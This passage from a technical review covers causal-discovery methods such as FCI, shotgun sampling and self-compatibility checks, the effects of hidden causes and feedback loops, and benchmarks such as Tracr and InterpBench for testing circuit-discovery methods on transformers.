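Common input adds nothing to this formula. With X hidden, no path leads from Y to Z, so their effective interaction is zero, as an experimenter would also find. X appears in the theory as noise shared by Y and Z. Brinkman and colleagues leave this noise out of their main calculation, but they warn that a fitting procedure that ignores it may attribute its effects to the interactions. A method that learns from recordings alone can therefore report a relayed effect as direct and also mistake shared noise for an effect.

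They also calculate how much hidden relays distort connection strengths in random networks of 1,000 neurons, where a fifth of the possible connections exist. If typical weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, the typical distortion, relative to the typical true weight, is approximately

k√(1 − f) × (1 + 1.5k²(1 − f)),

where f is the fraction of neurons recorded and k combines the strength of the weights with the neurons' gain. For the strongest weights they tried, k is about 0.37. The formula then gives 0.44 with 1 per cent of the neurons recorded, 0.29 with half and 0.12 with 90 per cent. (Their full numerical calculation, which includes longer paths, reaches about 0.5.) The size of the network does not enter the formula, so a recording of 1 per cent is no safer in a larger network. If weights shrink in proportion to the number of inputs instead, the leading term is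 about 14 times smaller here and keeps falling as the network grows.

Almost every pair of recorded neurons has some effective interaction, because a path between them nearly always exists in a large random network. A method that penalises arrows to obtain a sparse graph may therefore assume a sparsity that the recorded variables no longer have.

In a feedforward network, hidden relays can create or change only forward interactions, so they add no interactions between features in the same layer.

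### Recording overlapping subsets in turn

Suppose an instrument can record only two of X, Y and Z at a time. Recording each pair in turn gives a covariance of 0.8 for X and Y, 0.8 for X and Z, and 0.64 for Y and Z. X explains a covariance of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between Y and Z, which leaves zero. The false edge between Y and Z therefore disappears, even though the instrument never recorded all three variables together.

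Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, apply this idea to networks of spiking neurons. They named the design after shotgun sequencing, which assembles a genome from overlapping fragments. The design works because they approximate the likelihood with a formula that depends only on each neuron's firing rate and the covariances between pairs of neurons.

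Their demonstration uses 50 neurons, of which 16 are not connected to one another but share inputs from the other 34. When they recorded only those 16, they inferred many false connections, even with 500 million time steps of data. When they spread the same number of observations over the whole network, 16 neurons at a time, the false connections largely disappeared. In a separate test with 50 neurons and 5.5 hours of simulated activity, they recorded two neurons at a time. The inferred weights had a correlation of about 0.84 with the true ones, and only 4 of the 448 nonzero weights had the wrong sign.

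The design assumes that the choice of neurons to record does not depend on their activity, and that every pair of neurons is recorded together often, both at the same time step and one step apart. A steady scan across the tissue fails the second condition because it never records distant neurons together. The required recording time grows as N/p², where N is the number of neurons and p is the fraction recorded at once, so halving p quadruples the time. *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (Soudry, Keshri and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version, adds that the bias disappears completely only if the experiment eventually covers every neuron and every input to the circuit. Brinkman and colleagues point out that some neurons in a living animal remain unobserved.

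### Algorithms that allow hidden causes

FCI addresses the problem by changing what an edge can mean. According to Averin and colleagues, it starts by deleting links as PC does. It then tries more conditioning sets, because hidden causes can make them necessary, and marks the ends of the remaining edges. An arrowhead at Y means that Y does not cause the variable at the other end, a tail means that it does, and a circle means that this is undetermined. A double-headed edge Y↔Z therefore means that neither variable causes the other and that they have a hidden common cause.

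Given only Y and Z from the example, FCI returns an edge with a circle at each end, meaning that Y may cause Z, Z may cause Y, or something else may cause both. FCI needs other variables to narrow this down. Let P be a recorded cause of Y alone and Q a recorded cause of Z alone. P is independent of Z, but conditioning on Y makes them dependent, so the edge between Y and Z must have an arrowhead at Y. By the same argument with Q, it must also have one at Z. FCI therefore returns Y↔Z, which is correct. PC's rules produce the same two arrowheads, but PC can only represent them as a contradiction.

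FCI still assumes causal faithfulness and the causal Markov condition, so cancelling paths and noiseless copies cause errors in it as they do in PC. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025) explain in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* that FCI can also delete real edges because it tests each pair of variables with many conditioning sets, and each additional test raises the chance that one will show independence by chance. In a simulation with hidden variables from *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025), 92 per cent of the links that FCI reported were correct, but it found only 71 per cent of the true links. For arrow directions, the figures were 70 and 46 per cent. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) describes FCI as computationally infeasible for large graphs and proposes a faster variant,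 RFCI.

A method can score well overall without finding any hidden causes. Ramsey and colleagues included a deliberately crude method that never tests for hidden causes and cannot return a double-headed edge, and in their simulations it was often as accurate as more careful algorithms. A synthetic test should therefore score confounded pairs separately. It also should not treat an ordinary arrow in FCI's output as ruling out confounding, because, as *FoundCause* (2026) explains, a correct output shows an ordinary arrow from Y to Z when Y causes Z and the two also have a hidden common cause.

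Another approach assumes there are few hidden causes. In *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, Yu and Honorio (2026) study linear systems and split the inverse covariance matrix into a sparse matrix, which represents dependencies among the recorded variables, and a low-rank matrix, which represents the combined influence of the hidden ones. With p recorded variables, s edges and r hidden causes, the number of samples needed grows with the larger of s log p and rp. This approach could suit a circuit in which a handful of omitted components affect many recorded ones. It is less promising when the omitted variable is the prompt, which can influence activations in many independent ways.

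### Checking whether the graphs agree

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that needs no ground truth. The analyst runs one algorithm on several subsets of the variables and tests whether a single causal model could account for all the resulting graphs.

For example, given P, Y and Z, PC returns P→Y←Z, in which Z causes Y. Given Q, Y and Z, it returns Q→Z←Y, in which Y causes Z. No acyclic model allows both, so at least one of PC's assumptions must be false. FCI's graphs for the same two subsets are compatible, because Y↔Z satisfies both.

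Comparing subsets requires a rule for what a correct graph looks like after some variables are omitted. Faller and colleagues use the latent projection, which has an arrow from Y to Z if a directed path leads from Y to Z through omitted variables, and a double-headed edge between them if they have an omitted common cause. Using the same rule for a benchmark's reference graph would remove the ambiguity about indirect effects in *TCD-Arena*'s confounding test.

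The graph of the full set can be right even when the check fails. PC finds the correct graph for X, Y and Z together but a wrong one for Y and Z alone, because leaving out X makes it a hidden common cause. Faller and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the analyst still has no good reason to trust the full graph.

Passing the test is also weak evidence if an algorithm's graphs rule out little. One example algorithm sorts the variables by a fixed rule, draws every possible arrow in that order and adds a double-headed edge between every pair, so its graphs always agree. For less trivial algorithms, the incompatibility score correlated with structural Hamming distance in simulations.

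Both this check and FCI's double-headed edge need suitable extra variables. With only Y and Z, a single dataset cannot reveal the hidden cause. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) instead uses several datasets, each from a different environment. If the distribution of the hidden cause X differs between environments, Y in one record carries information about X in that environment, and so about Z in a second record from the same environment, even after conditioning on the second record's Y. Without a hidden common cause, this dependence disappears. The theorem assumes that the mechanisms behind all the variables change independently between environments. Different kinds of text could serve as environments for a language model, but the model's weights are the same for all of them.

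### What analysts leave out of artificial networks

In an artificial network, hidden variables result from the analyst's choices. When Meherab and colleagues kept 64 of their 256 features, the other 192 became possible hidden causes, as did whatever the sparse autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The shotgun design is easy to carry out because a researcher can rerun the same prompts and record a different subset each time. However, it can't cover features missing from the dictionary, and even a complete record would leave observational methods with the problem of noiseless copies.

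In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how much observation and intervention differ in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used two methods to predict how removing a feature would change the log-probability of the model's answer. One used a regression on the feature's activation, and the other used the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the regression in 17 to 35 per cent.

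The lower range is below chance partly because the regression uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues also prove that the gap between the regression's prediction and the gradient's has three sources, and only one of them, the omitted-variable term, corresponds to hidden causes. Another arises when the model's response is curved, and the third when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. In the linear system of X, Y and Z, the omitted-variable term accounts for all of the 0.39.

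Setting Y directly removes that term because it cuts the arrow from X to Y. This works for any number of unrecorded causes, and the researcher doesn't need to know what they are. But the intervention must change Y alone, and patching the whole output of an attention head also changes everything else the head writes to the residual stream. Finding that Y has no effect on Z also does not show that X affects Z.

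An intervention on Y also leaves open whether its effect is direct. Suppose that Y affects Z only through M, and that an unrecorded H affects both M and Z:

M = Y + H + E

Z = M + H + V

H, E and V are independent, with variance one. A researcher who sets Y at random correctly finds that each unit of Y raises Z by one. To see whether any of this effect bypasses M, the researcher might regress Z on Y and M. The regression gives Y a weight of −0.5, which looks like a negative direct effect. This happens because, for a given M, a higher Y implies a lower H + E, and so on average a lower H, which lowers Z. Setting M as well as Y gives the correct direct effect, zero. If M is unrecorded, the researcher can't do this, and Y appears to affect Z directly.

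In a transformer, the researcher can hold every other component at its original value, including those outside the graph, and rerun the later layers. Any remaining change in Z came from Y through the residual stream without passing through another component.

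## Testing acyclicity with recurrent networks

A hidden common cause misleads a method because the record leaves something out. Feedback can mislead it even when the record is complete. The smallest example has two variables that affect each other:

Y = 0.5Z + U

Z = 0.5Y + V

The noise terms U and V are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Solving the equations gives Y = (U + 0.5V)/0.75 and Z = (0.5U + V)/0.75. Y and Z each have a variance of 2.22, and their covariance is 1.78, so their correlation is 0.8.

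### Fitting an acyclic graph to a loop

An acyclic graph can have only one arrow between Y and Z, and the best-fitting weight for it is 0.8. The variances are equal, so NOTEARS scores both directions equally. If the noise is Gaussian, the acyclic model Z = 0.8Y + W, where W is independent noise with variance 0.8, has exactly the same joint distribution as the loop. But it predicts the effects of interventions incorrectly. Setting Y changes Z by 0.5 per unit, not 0.8, and setting Z changes Y by 0.5 per unit, while the graph Y→Z predicts no change.

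Dropping the acyclicity penalty doesn't solve the problem, because regressing each variable on the other gives 0.8 in both directions. Regression assumes that the noise in an equation is independent of the causes in that equation, and *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that this can fail in a loop. Here V affects Z and Z affects Y, so Y partly depends on V, which adds 0.3 to the slope.

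Negative feedback can hide the loop altogether. If the weight from Z to Y is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the covariance is zero. PC then deletes the link, although Y and Z still affect each other.

The *TCD-Arena* paper found no meaningful way to increase cyclicity in steps, but in this system we can do so by raising the return weight b from zero while keeping the weight from Y to Z at 0.5. The slope of Z on Y is (0.5 + b)/(1 + b²), which is 0.5 at b = 0, 0.71 at b = 0.25 and 0.8 at b = 0.5. The true effect of Y on Z is 0.5 throughout.

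We can tell this loop from a hidden common cause by adding P and Q from the FCI example, where P directly affects only Y and Q directly affects only Z. In that example P was independent of Z, but in the loop P affects Z through Y, and P and Z remain dependent even given Y and Q. PC therefore keeps a false link between P and Z, and another between Q and Y. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) describes Thomas Richardson's Cyclic Causal Discovery algorithm, which allows for feedback. It builds on a theorem that a linear system at equilibrium has the independences its graph implies, even if the graph has cycles.

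*Causal Structure Learning* (2017) distinguishes between a cyclic system having a unique solution and converging to it. If both weights were 2, the equations would still have a unique solution, again with a correlation of 0.8, but repeated updating would move the values away from it. A generator of cyclic systems should therefore check that each system converges before and after every intervention in the test.

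### Unrolling the loop

A recurrent network computes each state from the previous one. Unrolling the network, which means giving each step its own variables, replaces the loop between Y and Z with arrows from Y₁ to Z₂, from Z₂ to Y₃ and so on. Pooling the Y variables into one variable and the Z variables into another restores the loop. According to *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025), a pooled cyclic model is appropriate when a study concerns equilibrium behaviour, or when recordings are too infrequent to capture the fastest feedback.

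The pooled correlation depends on whether the noise changes between steps. If U and V stay fixed while the network settles, the correlation is 0.8. If the network draws new noise at every step, Y and Z have a correlation of zero within a step, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the other's value one step later. Regressing each state on the previous one then recovers both weights of 0.5 exactly.

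Averaging over steps removes this advantage by turning an acyclic record into a cyclic one. The averages satisfy the same equations as the original loop, apart from small differences at the two ends of the sequence, because averaging both sides of the update rule leaves the weights unchanged. With new noise at every step, the correlation between the averages is 0.5 over two steps, 0.75 over ten, and close to 0.8 over a hundred.

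Averaging activations over tokens doesn't always have this effect in a language model. When Meherab and colleagues averaged over a prompt, the text was fixed, so an average at layer 10 could affect an average at layer 11 but not the reverse.

When a language model generates text, its late layers can affect its early layers at the next step, because each output token becomes part of the next input. The causal graph can therefore contain cycles if an analyst averages a feature's activity over a whole answer or records only whether the feature was active at any point in it. Some newer models also have feedback that bypasses text, because they pass an internal state from the end of one reasoning step into the start of the next.

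### False connections despite unlimited data

Unrolling requires a correct model of each step. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that when the model is wrong, even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell in a circuit tend to infer connections between cells that are highly correlated but unconnected. The Fiete Lab's short summary of the work, *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*, describes the typical result as an overestimate of connectivity.

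Das and Fiete attribute the false connections to a mismatch between the circuit's true dynamics and the model that the method fits. A method that fits the right model can trace the correlation between two unconnected cells to the indirect routes that produced it. If the model is wrong, those routes account for only part of the correlation, and the method infers a false connection to explain the rest. They consider some mismatch inevitable in real systems.

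Three neurons in a row are enough to show the mechanism. Neuron 2 exchanges signals with neurons 1 and 3, which have no connection to each other:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + wx₂(t) + noise

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + wx₁(t) + wx₃(t) + noise

x₃(t+1) = 0.5x₃(t) + wx₂(t) + noise

The noise has variance one and is independent across neurons and steps. With every step recorded, regressing each state on the previous one recovers all the weights, including the zero between neurons 1 and 3. If the analyst records only every second step but treats the recordings as consecutive, the regression gives the real connections a weight of w and adds a false connection of weight w² between neurons 1 and 3. Inverting the covariance matrix of simultaneous activity, as Huang did, gives the same two numbers.

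| Real weight w | Correlation of neurons 1 and 3 | False weight between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

These values assume unlimited data and no unrecorded neurons. As the recurrent connections become stronger, the false connection grows faster than the real ones, from a tenth of their weight to almost a third. (Above a w of about 0.35, the activity grows without limit.)

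Earlier simulations fit this account. *Mean Field Theory For Non-Equilibrium Network Reconstruction* (2010) compares two models on data from a realistic network. Both models simplify the network, but the one that included the order of events separated connected pairs from unconnected pairs well. With the other, an equilibrium model that ignores the order of events, the ranges of weights for the two groups overlapped completely.

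*A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) reports that its method tolerated several departures from the model it assumed. But the method failed when a fraction of the neurons drove the rest so strongly that many cells fired together, and its estimates were then wrong even for the weakly coupled part of the network. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety in the recorded activity.

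### Recording away from equilibrium

Das and Fiete propose pushing the circuit far from equilibrium with a simple suppressive drive and recording it shortly afterwards, which they write "might ameliorate" the bias. This is easier than stimulating many cells in separate, precise patterns.

The three-neuron circuit shows why this could work. With w at 0.3 and all the neurons starting at zero, their activity after one step is pure noise and contains no information about connections. After two steps, signals have crossed single connections but have had little time to circulate, and the correlation between neurons 1 and 3 is 0.07 instead of 0.49. Their false coupling in the inverse covariance matrix is about 10 per cent as strong as a real one, compared with 30 per cent at equilibrium. But the remedy depends on the kind of mismatch. Suppression doesn't help an analyst who records every second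 step, because their regression gives w and w² from any starting point.

Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, use timing instead. A direct connection produces a fast peak in the correlation between two neurons, and longer routes produce slower ones, so the fastest fluctuations mostly reflect direct connections. They simulated 1,000 neurons, recorded 200 of them for 5.6 hours and reconstructed the connections among those 200 without modelling the other 800. Their theory requires steady activity that is not synchronised across the network, which excludes recordings dominated by a few collective patterns, as is common in strongly recurrent circuits.

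An artificial recurrent network is an easier case than a brain because a researcher can record every step and reset the state exactly. The update equations are also known, so any mismatch comes from the simplified model the researcher chooses to fit.

Perturbations can also reduce a separate error, which comes from limited data and shrinks as the recording gets longer. For linear dynamics, Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, give the expected squared error as approximately

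(total noise variance / T) × Σ 1/μᵢ,

where T is the number of time steps and the μᵢ are the variances of the activity along its principal directions. Two variables with variance one and a correlation of 0.8 have principal variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The sum of reciprocals is 5.6, compared with 2 for uncorrelated variables, so the same accuracy takes almost three times as much data. A good perturbation therefore adds variation in the directions that have the least.

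### Using perturbations to detect a loop

In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) build a direct test of whether a method can tell a loop from a one-way connection. They use two brain areas, A and B, that are always active together or silent together. In the first version, A drives B, while in the second, each area has its own input and can activate the other. They choose the input probabilities so that both versions produce identical data. If the areas are active in half of the trials, silencing B leaves A active in 50 per cent of trials in the one-way version and in 29 per cent in the loop.

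They then trained two circuits of 500 simulated spiking neurons to produce nearly the same activity. One circuit had no connections from B back to A. They fitted recurrent networks to recordings of all 500 neurons and tested the fitted networks on perturbations that were not in the training data.

A generic network fitted the ordinary activity slightly better than one with biological constraints, but it was much worse at predicting the effects of perturbation. For the change in the share of trials where A was active, its predictions were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. Two constraints helped most: each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, and inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area.

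This supports Das and Fiete's point about mismatch, but the comparison favours the constrained network because Sourmpis and colleagues built the reference circuits with the same two constraints. On recordings from mice, where no such match was guaranteed, the gap was smaller, with average errors of 16 and 21 points.

An average error of 7 points does not show that the constrained network found the loop, because silencing B changed the share of active trials by only 3 points in the circuit with feedback and not at all in the one without. Sourmpis and colleagues instead looked for an early rise in A's activity when they stimulated B, which is a sign of direct feedback. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

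The measured effect also depends on the type of perturbation. In the loop of Y and Z, holding Y at a new value shows Y's direct effect on Z, which is 0.5 per unit. Adding 1 to Y's input and letting the loop run raises Y by 1.33 and Z by 0.67, because part of the change returns to Y through Z. In larger circuits, *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks* finds that indirect routes contribute more to the response as recurrent coupling gets stronger, so a map of responses differs from the map of connections.

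### Recurrent structural causal models as generators

*CausalArena* and most other benchmarks contain only acyclic graphs. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) built a large source of cyclic graphs for a different purpose. They generated each training sequence with a new recurrent structural causal model and trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on 150 billion tokens of this artificial data. The transformer learned to predict real text from context without having seen any in training.

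Each of these models has 8 to 32 nodes with values between −1 and 1. Every node has two to eight parents, possibly including itself. At each step, node i updates as

hᵢ(t+1) = clip(σᵢ(fᵢ(parents at t)) + noise),

where the generator draws fᵢ from six families, including linear maps, small neural networks and decision trees, and σᵢ is a simple function such as tanh. "Clip" keeps the result within range. Some nodes update only every second, fourth or later step, which creates long-range dependence. Some models apply two such updates per step. The generator then reduces each of the first eight nodes to one of two levels and combines the eight bits into one of 256 tokens. The other nodes stay hidden.

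The code is public, so an interpretability researcher could save the graph and the node values along with the tokens. Testing acyclicity would still require several changes. First, the generator needs an acyclic setting. Every node currently has at least two parents, so at least one of them is a different node, and following those parents backwards through a finite graph eventually returns to a node already visited. A researcher could put the nodes in a fixed order, let the first ones have no parents, and multiply every self-loop and backward connection by a strength that rises from 0 to 1.

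The published settings also violate several assumptions at once. Up to 24 nodes are hidden, and the tokens keep only one bit from each visible node. Using the full values of all the nodes would isolate the effect of feedback. A later test that hides some nodes would need a reference graph for the rest. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (2016) gives a condition under which one can remove variables from a cyclic model without changing what it implies about interventions on the remaining variables.

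The listed parents also need checking, because a decision tree may never use one of its inputs, and clipping can hide an input's effect. The builder should vary each parent while holding the others fixed and keep only the arrows from parents that affect the child.

With these changes, the generator could be used to test structure learning on node values. Testing a method on the trained transformer is harder because the causal model changes with every sequence while the transformer's weights stay the same. The transformer therefore has to infer each model from the tokens, and it may do so without representing the nodes separately. Researchers would need to train a network on one fixed causal model, then intervene on its activations to show that it computes the nodes as intended.

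### Causal structure between latent reasoning steps

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied language models that reason in hidden states instead of words. They used two designs, Coconut and CODI, in versions based on GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B. In Coconut, the final hidden state at each step becomes the input to the next. In CODI, training aligns the hidden states with those of a model that reasons in text. Both designs have six latent steps.

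The first experiment replaced one step's state with zeros and let the model continue. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, this changed several models' answers in 10 to 20 per cent of cases or more. On CommonsenseQA, the figure mostly stayed below 10 per cent. The effect varied by step and was often largest in the middle steps.

To draw a graph, they zeroed step t, stopped the model at a later step s and measured how much its probabilities for the correct answer's tokens had shifted. They used the average shift as the weight of the edge from t to s. The diagrams show only the strongest outgoing edge of each step, and only if its weight is at least a tenth of the largest weight.

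In models that reason in text, at least 60% of the influence ran between neighbouring steps, compared with 33% if influence were spread evenly over the 15 pairs. In the latent models, many of the strongest edges skipped steps, and in Coconut they often ran from an early step straight to the last. Li and colleagues conclude that influence often bypasses the steps in between.

The measurement doesn't establish this, because an edge weight includes indirect effects. In a pure chain, each step affects only the next. If each step passes on 90 per cent of a disturbance, and the answer is three times as sensitive to the state at step 6 as at step 2, zeroing step 1 has about twice as much effect at step 6 (0.9⁵ × 3 ≈ 1.8) as at step 2 (0.9). The diagram would then show an edge from step 1 to step 6 even though there is no direct route between them. Direct routes are possible in these models, since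 later steps can attend to earlier ones. To find them, a researcher could zero step 1, hold steps 2 to 5 at their original values and read the answer at step 6.

Another problem with the comparison is that text reasoning could look more local because the intervention has less reach in the text models. Li and colleagues define the state of a text step as the last layer's output at the step's final token. In an ordinary transformer, that output has no direct effect on later tokens and influences them only through the next token. In Coconut, the corresponding state is the whole input to the next step.

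Li and colleagues note that zeroing may push a model into states it never normally enters, although five other replacements gave similar patterns in the cases they checked. Their graph is unrolled and allows only forward edges, so it is acyclic by construction. Since the true graph of these models is unknown, a synthetic test could start from a latent reasoner with a known chain of steps, add a direct connection from step 1 to step 6, and raise the connection's weight from zero. The method should report the connection only when its weight is above zero.

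## Transformers built around a known circuit

Researchers have two ways to build a transformer that runs a chosen algorithm. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program directly into weights. The transformers in InterpBench, a collection released in 2024, were instead trained until their parts responded to interventions as the matching variables in a program would.

### From a program to weights

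*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position independently, roughly as an MLP does. A selector lists which positions each position reads from, like an attention head's pattern. An aggregate operation averages a value over the selected positions, as the head does.

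*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) uses as its main example a three-line program that computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". `is_x = (tokens == "x")` produces 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the ones and zeros over the selected positions. For the input "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

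Tracr first converts the program into a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, assigns these to layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Then it writes out the weight matrices.

In the example, the MLP in the first layer reads the token and writes `is_x` into a dimension reserved for it. The head in the second layer compares positions. Tracr multiplies the head's attention scores by 100, so the head attends evenly to the selected positions and gives almost no attention to the rest. At "c", it gives each of the first three tokens a weight of 1/3 and writes 1/3 into the dimension for `frac_prevs`. The model also contains a head and an MLP that do nothing, because every layer must have both.

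The known circuit therefore runs from the token to the first MLP, then to the second-layer head, and then to the output. The head also takes the positions as input. Setting `is_x` to 0 at the first position should change the output to 0, 0, 0, 1/4, because the head recomputes its averages.

Compiled models can also behave identically while using different mechanisms. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One applies a single rule to the pair, and the other combines separate checks on the previous and current tokens. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters, so telling them apart requires examining their internals.

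Tracr's weights are very unlike those of a trained model, and most of them are zero. Each variable keeps its own dimensions throughout the network, even in layers that don't use it, whereas trained networks tend to pack many features into overlapping directions. Tracr's attention patterns are all-or-nothing, and its models omit layer normalisation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that these models often have more layers than the program needs. A method could do well on them just by detecting which weights are nonzero.

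Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream. The example program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8), so the compiler's labels no longer described the model exactly. The original had a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number.

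### Training a network to follow the program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) use the compiled model as the high-level causal model, H, and train a new transformer, N, to match it. N has up to four heads per layer, usually more than H needs. A map, Π, assigns each head in H to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of N, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer. Any part of N without a counterpart in H is outside the circuit.

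Training uses interchange interventions, which are activation patches made in both models at once. Given a base input b and a source input s, the procedure runs H on b but gives a variable V the value it has on s. It also runs N on b but gives the matching part, Π(V), its activation on s. The two outputs should agree, so the loss is

L_match = Σ Loss(IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V))),

where IntInv is the output after the intervention and the sum covers pairs of inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced this method, called interchange intervention training, and proves that H is a causal abstraction of N if the loss is zero.

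In that paper's smallest example, a network answers all four inputs correctly but fails some interventions. It computes "and" for two inputs, using one hidden unit for each. The units equal 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. Suppose both inputs are true, and a researcher replaces the first unit's value with its value when only the first input is true. The algorithm's answer stays "true" because the first input is true in both cases. But the unit falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which lowers the sum from 1.05 to 1, so the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible interventions fail in this way, and a single training update fixed all six.

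The matching loss never intervenes on parts outside the circuit. Suppose that H computes 3x + 2, and the matching part of N does the same, while two outside parts add x and −x to the output. The outside parts cancel, so N passes every test of the matching part, although swapping either outside part alone would change the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, W)),

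where W is a part outside the circuit and y_b is the correct answer for b. This penalises N if its answer changes when W receives its activation from another input. A third loss compares N's ordinary output with the correct answer. The matching and ordinary losses have a weight of 1, and the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of which follow RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs for the project, and the other 59 come from the TracrBench collection. The remaining model performs a simplified version of the indirect object task and has six layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Most models took one to eight hours to train on one GPU. The 2024 comparison of discovery methods used 16 of the program-based models.

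### Checking the planted circuit

All 16 models passed every matching and strictness test on held-out inputs. Gupta and colleagues then measured how often swapping a single component changed the output. In most models, no component outside the circuit had a measurable effect, and the largest effect in the others was 9 per cent. Without the strictness loss, several outside components had large effects.

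The labels are imperfect, however. In the model that copies its input, one component labelled as part of the circuit had no measurable effect, so a discovery method that correctly left it out would lose points.

Setting components to zero gave a different result. In one model, zeroing a single component outside the circuit changed every output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable. Strict training lets a component outside the circuit contribute a constant, which zeroing removes.

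A more worrying result came from setting all components outside the circuit to their average values at once. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. In the model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, and only 84 per cent stayed within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changing so many components can push a model into unfamiliar states. But if the outside components were constant at each position, replacing them with their averages for that position would change nothing. The drop could also come from many small effects adding up, or from outside components that compensate for one another when only one is changed.

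The 69 models added after the comparison were trained with a modified strictness loss that swaps a random half of the parts outside the circuit at once. The stated purpose was to discourage backup behaviour. The 16 models in the comparison were trained without this change.

These checks also apply to whole components rather than to the edges between them, which the main scores evaluate, so an extra edge whose effects cancelled out could pass every check.

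### How discovery methods scored

The 2024 comparison covered five methods:

- ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards from the output, patches one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every patch at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of the output measure.
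- EAP with integrated gradients averages that slope over several points between the original and altered activations.
- Node subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many.
- Edge subnetwork probing does the same for connections.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for edges, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. ACDC did best overall. For each other method, the table gives the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than that method's score on a randomly chosen model.

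| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

Gupta and colleagues report using an unpaired test, but their p-values fit a paired one, which compares two methods on the same model. A paired test could find a significant difference between edge probing and ACDC even with a figure so close to one half, because ACDC usually beat edge probing, but by a small margin. With ten comparisons among the five methods, a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence.

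The result for plain EAP may be due more to the test than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. For classification tasks, they also applied EAP to the cross-entropy loss, which is almost flat once a model is confident and correct. EAP multiplies by the slope of the loss, so its scores are small in that case. Averaging the slope over intermediate points helps because the loss is steeper there.

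A year later, *MIB* trained its own six-layer model on the indirect object task and measured the difference between the raw scores of two answers, which does not flatten in this way. Plain EAP scored 0.73 with patches from altered inputs, and the two versions with integrated gradients scored 0.71 and 0.81, so the large gap from 2024 was gone. Random rankings scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences on this single model mean little.

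Exact edge patching, which EAP approximates, scored 0.28. *MIB* suggests that this slow method may have scored low because it was run on fewer examples, or because testing edges one at a time misses their joint effects. Neither reason fully explains a score below chance, which means the ranking tended to put true edges near the bottom.

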